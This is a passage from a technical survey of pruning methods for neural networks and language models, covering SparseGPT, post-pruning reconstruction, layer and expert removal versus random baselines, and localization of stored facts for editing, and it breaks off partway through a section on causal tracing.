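Keeping the trained values of the remaining weights gave no advantage when whole filters or channels were removed, but it helped when individual weights were removed (unstructured pruning), especially on ResNet-50. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, training from scratch usually matched unstructured pruning, but in several cases it did worse at 95% sparsity.

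Liu and colleagues usually fine-tuned the pruned ImageNet networks for 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate used for the large network, but they gave the networks trained from scratch at least 90 epochs and the full schedule. Wang and colleagues later showed that a higher learning rate can raise a pruned network's accuracy by several points, so some of the advantage of training from scratch may come from the schedule. Newer pruning methods have also done better. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that its own method and several others beat retraining from random weights, particularly methods that adjust the weights and the mask together.

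Liu and colleagues then compared architectures, training all of them from scratch. Network Slimming, the method that pruned VGG-11, ranks channels across the whole network, which determines how many each layer keeps. In VGG-16, it kept nearly all 256 channels of the sixth layer but only about 48 of the 512 in the eleventh. Networks with layer widths chosen this way were as accurate as evenly shrunk networks with five times as many parameters.

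Liu and colleagues got similar accuracy when they averaged the layer widths over groups of layers and built new networks from the averages, so the exact widths weren't essential. A pattern taken from VGG-16 on one dataset also helped them design a VGG-19 for another. In ResNets and DenseNets, however, pruning removed similar shares from all parts of the network and often did no better than pruning every layer equally. As with pruning before training, a method can succeed because it divides the pruning well between layers.

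### How SparseGPT chooses and refits weights

Retraining a large language model takes so much computation that many researchers have tried to avoid it by choosing carefully which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also considers the size of the inputs they multiply, leave the remaining weights unchanged. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, and takes that adjustment into account when choosing which ones to remove.

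For each weight matrix, SparseGPT looks for a mask and new weights that keep the outputs close to the original ones on a sample of text. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, give its score for a weight wⱼ as

wⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, with H = XᵀX + λI.

Here X holds the inputs to the weight matrix, one row per token, and λI is a small addition that keeps H invertible. XᵀX measures how large each input is and which inputs rise and fall together. The score is the squared output error that remains after the other weights are adjusted to compensate as fully as possible for the deletion. This adjustment subtracts wⱼ/[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ times column j of H⁻¹ from the weights.

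Suppose that one output has three weights, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and that all three inputs have a sum of squares of 1. The first two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to them. Ignoring λ, deleting each weight has these effects:

| Weight (invented figures) | Magnitude and Wanda score | Error without refitting | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
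| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Magnitude and Wanda delete the third weight, and changing the other weights cannot compensate. SparseGPT deletes the second and raises the first from 1.0 to 1.72, which leaves about half as much error as deleting the third. Without this refit, deleting the second weight would give an error of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the third. A test that applies SparseGPT's mask to the original weights would therefore underrate SparseGPT's choice.

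SparseGPT refits the remaining weights as it prunes. It can prune a 175-billion-parameter model in under four and a half hours, according to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026). The refit matters most at high sparsity. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, LLaMA-2-7B had nearly the same perplexity at 50% sparsity with SparseGPT as with Wanda, which doesn't refit the weights. At 80% sparsity, its perplexity was 119 with SparseGPT and 2,226 with Wanda.

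### Language models before and after reconstruction

Wagner and colleagues gave the masks from all three methods the same additional repair, called local reconstruction. They trained the remaining weights of one transformer block at a time to reproduce the original block's outputs on 256 samples of text. In their main comparison, each method had to keep two weights in every group of four neighbours, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity that some graphics processors can exploit. Every method therefore removed exactly half of each matrix, so differences in how much was pruned from each layer can't explain any difference in results.

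| Perplexity at 2:4 sparsity | Magnitude, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, before | Wanda, after | SparseGPT, before | SparseGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 21,018 | 31.4 | 65.9 | 20.5 | 28.2 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.1 | 10.06 | 9.90 | 6.98 | 9.14 | 7.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,975 | 10.18 | 16.0 | 9.60 | 13.0 | 9.69 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 7.37 | 7.04 | 7.71 | 6.22 | 7.62 | 6.39 |
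| LLaMA-2-70B | 6.23 | 4.60 | 5.02 | 4.56 | 5.22 | 4.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 226 | 5.93 | 5.99 | 5.86 | 6.83 | 6.39 |

Before reconstruction, magnitude pruning ruined most of the Qwen models. Afterwards, its perplexity was within 0.1 of Wanda's in both of the largest models, and in Qwen-2.5-32B it was the lowest of the three methods. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks followed the same pattern. In Qwen-2.5-72B, reconstruction raised accuracy from 51.1% to 69.0% with magnitude pruning, but only from 69.3% to 69.9% with Wanda.

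SparseGPT's lead over Wanda in the smaller models also nearly disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from SparseGPT's built-in refit. Wagner and colleagues found that refitting each matrix separately, as SparseGPT does, reproduces each matrix's output well, but that small errors build up as the signal passes through the network. Refitting several matrices together, with a nonlinear function between them, lets some weights correct the errors of others. For LLaMA-3-8B pruned with Wanda, refitting each matrix separately gave a perplexity of 19.2, while refitting each attention part and each MLP as a unit gave 10.7.

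The choice of weights still mattered in smaller models and at higher sparsity. When half of LLaMA-3-8B's weights were removed without the 2:4 restriction, reconstruction reduced perplexity from 96.1 to 9.8 for magnitude pruning and from 9.1 to 8.1 for Wanda. At 80% sparsity, perplexity after reconstruction was 59.7 for Wanda and about 21,000 for magnitude pruning.

Perplexity can also understate the remaining difference. Wagner and colleagues reconstructed 2:4 models on code samples and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. LLaMA-3-8B solved 21.3% of the problems with Wanda's mask and 12.3% with the magnitude mask. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the figures were 54.9% and 54.4%.

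The gap between two methods for removing whole channels also shrank after reconstruction. With half of LLaMA-3-8B removed, perplexity was 46.3 for FLAP, which tends to keep channels whose inputs vary a lot, and 32.3 for Olica, a newer method. Reconstruction lowered these to 17.5 and 16.8.

Not every repair closes the gap. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) rescales the surviving weights without retraining. At 50% sparsity, this rescaling lowered the perplexity of the magnitude-pruned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 from 14.90 to 11.56, but raised that of the 13-billion-parameter version from 6.37 to 7.04. The kind of repair seems to matter more than the details of its loss function. Wagner and colleagues got similar results with two losses, and *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) found no significant benefit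 from using the same loss for pruning and recovery.

### Pruning a large model or training a small one

Reconstruction adjusts the inherited values only as far as a small text sample requires. Xu and colleagues retrained for much longer and asked whether the inherited values were needed at all, as Liu and colleagues had for image networks. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They compared the result with two networks trained from scratch, one on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and the other on all 250 billion.

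For structured pruning, the scratch network had the same smaller architecture as the pruned one. For sparse pruning, which removes individual weights, it kept the pruned network's mask but started from new random values. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

| Method | What it removes | Scratch, 50 billion | Pruned | Scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Blocks | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
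| Minitron-width | Channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Channels and heads | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Mainly channels | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Weights | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Weights | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Wanda, unrestricted | Weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, unrestricted | Weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

With equal training after pruning, the pruned network scored higher in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. The inherited values clearly helped, but more training reduced the advantage. With Minitron-depth, the lead fell from 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens to 0.8 after 500 billion. The lead also shrank as Minitron-depth removed more of the model, and disappeared when it removed 81%. Minitron-width still had a lead of 5.1 points when it removed that much.

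Xu and colleagues conclude that, with equal total data, training from scratch catches up with structured pruning but not with sparse pruning. Some of their results don't fit this. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, both structured, beat the longer scratch runs in accuracy and perplexity, while SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern did worse on both. Many of the differences are also small. The standard deviations they list for the eight benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for each average, and they didn't repeat the training runs to measure how much results vary.

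Even where sparse pruning won, more data might provide any knowledge the inherited values hold. Xu and colleagues point out that a network with a fixed sparse mask is hard to train from random values, so the scratch network was at a disadvantage. An ordinary dense network of about the same size is a useful second comparison. The one with Minitron-width's architecture reached 67.5% after 250 billion tokens, level with unrestricted SparseGPT and 0.6 points behind unrestricted Wanda. Its perplexity was slightly higher, at 8.69 against 8.44 for SparseGPT and 8.37 for Wanda.

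Training a structured network from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes roughly 40% less computation than the pruning route, which uses 200 billion of its 250 billion tokens to train the full 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who can download a trained large model avoids most of the pruning route's computation, so the comparison with 50 billion tokens is more relevant to them.

The same experiments show that perplexity immediately after pruning can be a poor predictor of perplexity after retraining. Minitron-width raised the model's perplexity to about 36,800, but retraining brought it down to 9.01. With the 2:4 pattern, Wanda started at 67.1 and SparseGPT at 20.3, and they finished at 9.15 and 8.90. Without the pattern, SparseGPT started at 11.9 and Wanda at 15.0, but SparseGPT finished slightly worse.

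### The missing random masks

Neither Wagner and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested random masks. Their results show that different scores can lead to similar networks after repair, but not that a random choice would do as well.

Magnitude pruning is not a substitute for a random baseline. If a layer's weights are normally distributed around zero, the half with the smallest magnitudes contains only about 7% of the sum of squared weights, while a random half contains 50% on average. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and equal in size, random pruning would cause about seven times as much squared error before repair. Real inputs differ greatly in size, which is why magnitude pruning does so badly in some language models, and the comparison with random pruning could differ there.

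The closest evidence from language models is the 2020 study of BERT, in which random subnetworks did almost as well as chosen ones when pruning removed whole units. But BERT is far smaller than the models above, and removing whole units is different from removing individual weights. A direct test would apply random 2:4 masks to the models that Wagner and colleagues used, then repair the pruned models with the same reconstruction. Every method would keep two weights in each group of four, so any remaining difference would have to come from which two it keeps.

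## Do importance scores beat simple rules for removing layers and experts?

Removing individual weights leaves matrices full of zeros, which only some hardware can take advantage of. Removing whole layers (transformer blocks) or whole experts makes a language model smaller on any machine. There are also far fewer layers or experts than weights to choose from, so simple rules can compete with importance scores. For layers, the rule "remove the last ones" has done at least as well as most importance scores. For experts, good scores do far better than chance, but which scores are good depends on the model and on how many experts are removed.

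### How Block Influence scores a layer

If xᵢ is the list of numbers for one token as it enters layer i, the layer's output is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + fᵢ(xᵢ),

where fᵢ stands for everything the layer computes. Deleting the layer removes fᵢ, so the next layer receives xᵢ instead of xᵢ₊₁. If the two lists are nearly the same, the deletion should do little damage.

*ShortGPT* (2024) introduced a score based on this idea, called Block Influence. It uses cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

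BIᵢ = 1 − average of (xᵢ · xᵢ₊₁) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁‖).

The average covers all tokens in a sample of text. Suppose a token enters a layer as the vector (3, 4) and leaves as (3.4, 3.7). The dot product is 25 and the lengths are 5 and about 5.02, so the cosine is 0.995 and the Block Influence is 0.005. The score depends only on direction, so a layer that doubled every number in the vector would score zero. The method removes the layers with the lowest scores.

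In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues use the angle itself, divided by 180 degrees, between the input of layer ℓ and the input of layer ℓ + n. They remove the whole run of n consecutive layers with the smallest angle, because that run changes the signal least.

### Removing the last layers first

In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of choosing which layers to remove: Block Influence, the Taylor score, two versions of magnitude, perplexity, random choice, and removing the last layers first. The perplexity method tries deleting each layer on its own, then removes the layers whose deletion raises perplexity least. They removed eight layers, a quarter of the total, from each of three models and six from the smaller Gemma2-2B. They then repaired every model with two passes of LoRA training on Alpaca-cleaned,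 a set of instructions and answers. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight multiple-choice tests. All the models except Qwen1.5-7B are versions trained to follow instructions.

| Selection | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 54.8 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
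| Last layers first | 49.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Perplexity | 45.5 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Taylor | 29.6 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| Block Influence | 39.3 | 41.9 | 49.5 | 40.8 |
| Magnitude (sum of absolute values) | 29.9 | 38.9 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Random | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.4 | 31.1 |

The last-layers rule came first on three models and a close second to Taylor on Gemma2-2B. It beat the perplexity criterion by an average of 5.3 points across the four models, and Block Influence by 7.8. It also led with half the layers removed.

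Guessing would score about 31% on these tests, so random removal reduced three of the four models to roughly guessing. Removal by magnitude did no better on Vicuna and Llama. But a plain random draw is a weak baseline for layers. Deleting the first layer of a transformer does much more harm than deleting almost any other, and a random draw of eight layers from 32 includes at least one of the first two 44% of the time. Lu and colleagues didn't try a stricter baseline that spares the first few layers and draws randomly from the rest. They also don't say how many random draws they made, so the much better result for random removal on Gemma2-2B could come from one lucky draw.

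The rule's lead over the perplexity criterion comes entirely from two of the eight tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, where it was ahead by 23.3 points on average. On the other six, it was 0.7 points behind. Block Influence trailed the rule on both groups.

Even the MMLU gap depended on how the pruned model was retrained. When Lu and colleagues replaced LoRA with direct training of the output layer and the last three remaining layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layers rule reached 58.1% and Taylor 57.0%, reducing the rule's lead from 4.7 points to 1.1. The Taylor-pruned model's MMLU score rose from 28.6% to 62.8%. Two passes through a small set of general instructions can hardly have retaught the model dozens of exam subjects, so most of that knowledge probably survived the removal of the layers.

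In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Lu and colleagues report larger margins over existing methods: 5.62 to 17.27 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2.36 to 19.45 on Llama-3-8B, and 4.34 to 9.59 on Llama-3-70B. These margins are for the whole recipe, which combines the last-layers rule with the better repair. The 17.27-point margin, for example, equals the difference in the 2024 results between the full recipe (58.07%) and Block Influence followed by LoRA (40.80%). When both removal rules were followed by LoRA, the gap was 11.9 points.

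Gromov and colleagues had already tried a similar rule. They removed the deepest layers but kept the very last one, because it changes its input more than almost any other. On Llama-2-70B, without further training to repair the model, accuracy on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, soon fell to about the level of guessing. Removing the layers chosen by angle did much less damage. After a small amount of further training on web text, the two selections performed nearly equally.

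One possible reason late layers are easy to remove is that they depend little on each other. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on all later ones. For the token being predicted, computations in the second half of the network hardly relied on one another. If late layers are this independent, removing several together should do little more harm than the total from removing each one alone.

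### Does a small change mean an unimportant layer?

Block Influence rests on the assumption that a layer matters little if it barely changes its input. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* by deleting layers one at a time from three models and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter. If the assumption were right, deleting layers with higher scores would cause larger drops in accuracy. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that the score accounts for, which is about 21%, 5% and 2%.

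The cosine score fails most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo, which scores very low even though deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average. Later layers can amplify a small change until it determines the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that for any dataset of distinct inputs and any small score ε, there is a transformer that answers everything correctly, but answers everything wrongly once it loses its lowest-scoring layer, whose score is ε. In their construction, the other layers score higher because they make large changes to numbers that never affect the answer. The proof shows only that such networks exist, so the measured correlations are better evidence about real models.

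They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random order of the 28 layers would be wrong in 27 cases out of 28 on average, or 96.4%, so the score is only slightly better than chance at matching ranks exactly, which is a harsh standard.

Hinostroza and colleagues propose ranking layers by the accuracy lost when each is deleted. This takes more computation and gives a different ranking for each task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved its mathematics accuracy by about 25% and reduced its coding accuracy by about 6%. Cosine scores hardly change between datasets, so they do not capture such differences.

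The choice of ranking can also change conclusions about what layers do. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell as soon as they removed any layers, while accuracy on MMLU held up. They suggested that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. But when Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers from LLaMA-3-8B by measured accuracy instead of angle, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone. Part of the early drop may therefore have come from removing the wrong layers. However, their ranking used training data from the task itself, which a general-purpose score doesn't have.

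In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined separately how the goal and the search procedure affect which layers are chosen for removal. They removed seven or nine layers from three 8-billion-parameter models, using seven search procedures and two goals. One goal was low perplexity on web text, and the other was a wide gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers to common-sense questions. In LLaMA3-8B, the layers chosen for low perplexity were mostly 9–12 and 22–26, whichever search they used, while those chosen for question answering were scattered through the network.

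When the goal stayed the same, a better search usually added only a few points. Average accuracy for LLaMA3-8B without seven layers ranged from 57.6% to 60.9% depending on the search, and removing the seven layers with the best individual scores gave 58.0%. Qwen3-8B without nine layers was an exception, with a range from 53.1% to 60.6%. Single-layer scores can fail because deleting one layer changes the input to every later one, so the damage from removing several layers isn't the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

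Kim and colleagues also ranked the perplexity-pruned models by perplexity and by accuracy. The rank correlations ran from −0.78 to about zero, so the models with the best perplexity were often not the most accurate. Each correlation rests on only seven models, some with almost identical perplexities, and even −0.78 is only borderline significant at the 5% level. The stronger evidence is that none of the six comparisons showed a strong positive correlation.

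### Keeping half the experts at random

Removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model saves memory but hardly changes the computation per token, because the router still picks the same number of experts from those that remain. The experts in a layer have no natural order, so a rule like "remove the last ones" can't be applied to them. The closest simple rule is to keep the experts the router uses most often.

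Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 in each layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. Every selection kept the same number of experts per layer, so the random baseline was layer-matched. Jha computed the importance scores from 3.15 million tokens, about 70% of them related to coding. The main test was HumanEval+, which checks whether the model's code runs correctly on 164 programming problems.

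The leading scores measure different things. Routing mass is the sum of the weights that the router gives an expert. REAP multiplies the router's weight by the size of the expert's output for each token the expert handles, then averages over those tokens. If expert A handles 1,000 tokens with an average product of 0.2 and expert B handles 100 with an average of 1.0, A ranks higher by token count but B ranks higher by REAP. A third score uses only the average output size. Jha's own contrastive score divides an expert's contribution on coding text by its contribution on general text.

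The table gives the share of problems solved without any repair. The full models solve 0.890 (Qwen) and 0.927 (Gemma).

| Selection | Qwen, half kept | Qwen, a quarter kept | Gemma, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 0.896 | 0.787 | 0.762 |
| Average output size | 0.884 | 0.720 | 0.610 |
| Routing mass | 0.872 | collapsed | 0.890 |
| Contrastive | 0.201 | collapsed | 0.640 |
| Random, one draw | 0.311 | collapsed | 0.091 |
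| Random, three draws | 0.268 ± 0.046 | | 0.142 ± 0.121 |

Keeping a random half of the experts left Qwen 57.9 points below the full model in the single draw, while REAP caused no loss that the test could detect. With only three draws, the evidence is the size of the gap. REAP scores nearly 14 standard deviations above the random average on Qwen, and routing mass scores about six above the random average on Gemma.

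No score was best in every case. On Qwen, routing mass was within 2.5 points of REAP with half the experts left, but with a quarter left, pruning by routing mass produced a model that couldn't complete the test. On Gemma, routing mass beat REAP by 12.8 points with half the experts left, and REAP fell to 0.000 with a quarter left. A score that works on one model may be useless on another, or on the same model with fewer experts left.

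The contrastive score did no better than chance on Qwen, even though it identifies real specialists in code. Pruning by this score keeps those specialists and so removes experts that contribute heavily to every kind of text, including the ones that handle basic syntax.

Jha also tried to measure importance directly by switching off a random half of Qwen's experts and comparing the loss with the loss when the other half was off, repeating this 2,000 times. When the data was split in two and each part was used to rank the experts, the two rankings shared an average of 16.7 of their top 64 experts per layer, compared with 16 expected by chance. The model built using this method's ranking produced degenerate text. Deletion can measure the importance of a single layer, but the effect of one expert among 256 was too small to detect this way.

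### Random experts in four more models

Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, included random selection in a comparison on four other models. Their own method, OptEP, doesn't score experts one by one. It looks for a set that together reproduces the full layer's output, because two high-scoring experts may do the same job. Some of their results, in percent, before any repair:

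| Model and test | Experts kept per layer | Random | Most used | REAP | OptEP | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 64 of 128 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, coding | 64 of 128 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, coding | 96 of 128 | 0.0 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 64 of 128 | 27.1 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.9 |
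| Mixtral-8x7B, mathematics | 4 of 8 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 47.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, mathematics | 6 of 8 | 20.2 | 9.0 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 47.6 |

Random selection failed completely on Qwen3-30B even when it removed only a quarter of the experts. With that many removed, keeping the most used experts worked as well as any other method on coding. With half removed, the model pruned by this rule solved almost no coding problems, while the models pruned by REAP and OptEP still solved more than 50%.

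On Mixtral with six of eight experts kept, keeping the most-used experts did worse than keeping six at random in both mathematics and coding. REAP beat random selection in mathematics by only 3.4 points. A random set of six already contains, on average, 4.5 of the six experts any method would choose. Mixtral also has few enough experts to try every combination. An exhaustive search for the set that best reproduced each layer's output didn't help much, scoring 25.0%, no better than OptEP.

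### Why do layers and experts give different results?

Random selection does badly for both layers and experts, so the contrast between them is smaller than it first appears. Removing a random quarter of the layers reduced three of four models to chance accuracy, and removing a random quarter of the experts left both Qwen3 models unable to solve any coding problems. The two cases differ in how importance scores compare with the best simple rule. Choosing layers by position alone worked as well as most scores, while choosing experts by usage sometimes matched REAP and sometimes failed badly.

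The amount removed doesn't explain this, because the last-layers rule did best whether a quarter or half of the layers were removed. REAP's advantage over keeping the most-used experts does grow as more experts are removed, but both methods beat random selection by about 60 points on Qwen3-30B when only a quarter are removed.

Repair explains more of the difference between the layer and expert results. The layer comparisons in which simple rules did well all included fine-tuning, and without it the deepest-layers rule lost clearly to the angle-based choice. The main expert comparisons had no repair. Repair can help experts too. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues refitted the experts that OptEP had kept in Mixtral, and with four of eight left, the model's mathematics score rose from 12.9% to 28.2%. Jha retrained Qwen with a quarter of its experts left, without changing the experts themselves,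 and recovered about half of REAP's loss on HumanEval+. But neither study repaired a randomly selected set of experts, so the gap between importance-based and random selection after repair is unknown. It could be much smaller, as it was for individual weights.

The text used to compute the scores may also matter. Lu and colleagues computed Block Influence and Taylor from 1,280 tokens, in ten book passages of 128 tokens each. The expert studies used hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, mostly from the same kind of task used to test the model. In Lu and colleagues' separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Taylor's average accuracy was about 36% with ten passages or fewer and 55% with 30 or more, which would beat the last-layers rule's 52.7%. Their main comparison lists 48% for ten passages, so the two experiments don't quite agree. Some of the simple rule's advantage may come from computing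 the scores on too little text.

The kind of test also affects the results. Most of the layer studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to give the right option the highest probability. The expert studies had models write programs or solutions, where an early mistake can spoil the rest. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that models with layers removed recovered much less on GSM8K and HumanEval+ than on classification tests, and lost basic skills such as arithmetic and balancing parentheses. Comparing layer-selection rules on generative tasks might show clearer differences between the rules.

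Perplexity can even reverse the result for experts. On held-out coding text, the full Qwen model in Jha's study had a perplexity of 5.38, and the version with half its experts chosen by REAP had 5.49. The version with a random half had 4.82, the best of the three, although it solved fewer than a third of the programming problems. In a perplexity test, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so its own mistakes never build up. When the random-half version had to write code by itself, it fell into repetition.

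## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to edit it?

Fact editing has a narrower aim than removing layers or experts. It is meant to change one answer, such as the country a model gives for Paris, and leave everything else alone. One approach is to find the weights that hold the fact and change those. Methods for finding these weights beat random selection, often by a wide margin, but in the best-known test, the estimated location of a fact was almost useless for deciding where to edit it. More recent work suggests that some layers are better to edit than others, though one choice of layers can serve for a whole set of facts.

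### How researchers locate a fact

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) scores the neurons inside each MLP. A neuron here is one activation hᵢ between the up-projection and the down-projection. The MLP multiplies each hᵢ by vᵢ, the neuron's column of the down-projection, and sums the results to produce its output.

To score the neurons for a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is", the method applies integrated gradients to their activations, averaging how steeply the probability of "Dublin" changes as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. The score is

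Aᵢ = hᵢ × (average slope along the way).

A neuron with an activation of 2.0 and an average slope of 0.05 scores 0.1. The highest-scoring neurons are the knowledge neurons. Suppressing them weakened a model's recall of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The experiments used only fill-in-the-blank prompts.

Causal tracing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), looks for the point in the computation where information about the fact is present:

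1. Run the model on a prompt and save its internal states at every token and layer.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so that the model loses the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved state at one token and layer (in practice, at several neighbouring layers).
4. Measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

In one example from Hase and colleagues, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923, and noise reduces this to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.40, the tracing effect would be (0.40 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 43% of the full recovery. Tracing tests activations, not weights, so a state that restores the answer carries the needed information, but earlier weights may have put it there.

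Averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. ROME, the editing method introduced in "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022), rewrites one of these MLPs. Its edits generalized best and changed other facts least at the last subject token and in the middle layers. The paper presented this agreement between tracing and editing as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts.

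### Finding planted and memorised text

Researchers can test a localization method by planting information in weights they choose. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained only a random 1% or 0.1% of the down-projection columns until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether each localization method could identify the corresponding neurons.

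The comparison covered five methods. The first was the knowledge-neuron score, listed below as IG. Activations scores each neuron by how strongly it responds. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures the effect. Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from pruning, freeze the model's weights and learn a mask over all the neurons together, aiming to keep the model reciting the passage with as few neurons as possible.

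Every method selected the same share of neurons in each layer, as did the random baseline, so the baseline is layer-matched. Randomly selecting 0.5% of the neurons finds 0.5% of the planted ones on average. When the sentence was trained into 0.1% of the columns, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of them in three of four models, also by selecting 0.5% of the neurons. All five methods did far better than chance. Some trained columns may not contribute to the memory, so a method that misses a few hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

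The second benchmark used passages that the models had memorised during ordinary training, where nobody knows the true location. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons located for one passage and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in that passage and in the other memorised ones. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points after 0.5% of the neurons were off:

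| Method | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, others | Pythia-2.8B, target | Pythia-2.8B, others | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 | | |
| IG | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
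| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Randomly chosen neurons did almost no damage, so they are an easy baseline to beat. Activations, the closest method here to a trivial rule, achieved about half of Hard Concrete's effect on the target. The learned masks clearly improve on Activations, but comparing them only with random neurons would have made their contribution look about twice as large.

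Zero-Out measures each neuron's effect directly, but it was never the best method. As with layers, the effect of deleting several neurons together wasn't the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. Chang and colleagues think the two pruning methods did best because they evaluate many neurons at once.

The "others" columns show whether the neurons belong to one passage in particular. Switching off random neurons harms the target and the other passages equally. Switching off the neurons Hard Concrete selected harmed the target about twelve times as much as the other passages in GPT2-XL, but only four times as much in Pythia-6.9B. The other passages harmed were often related to the target. Switching off the neurons for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with each other. Either the method fails to isolate the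 right neurons, or the model uses the same neurons for several related texts, in which case no method could cleanly remove one passage by switching off whole neurons.

The memories were also spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, Chang and colleagues compared switching off about 300 neurons across 47 layers with switching off 300 in a single layer. Switching off neurons across layers erased more of the target passage than switching off those in any single layer except the first, where it also badly damaged the other passages.

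Chang and colleagues point out that reciting a passage word for word is different from having learned a fact, because a model that has learned a fact should recognise it when it is reworded. These results therefore show that localization can find memorised text, but they don't show whether it can find facts.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

In the 2022 paper, tracing and editing both gave their strongest results in the middle layers when averaged over a large set of facts. Such averages can agree even if the two methods' results for individual facts do not. Hase and colleagues therefore tested the connection for each of 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered correctly. They used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, editing at each of nine layers in turn.

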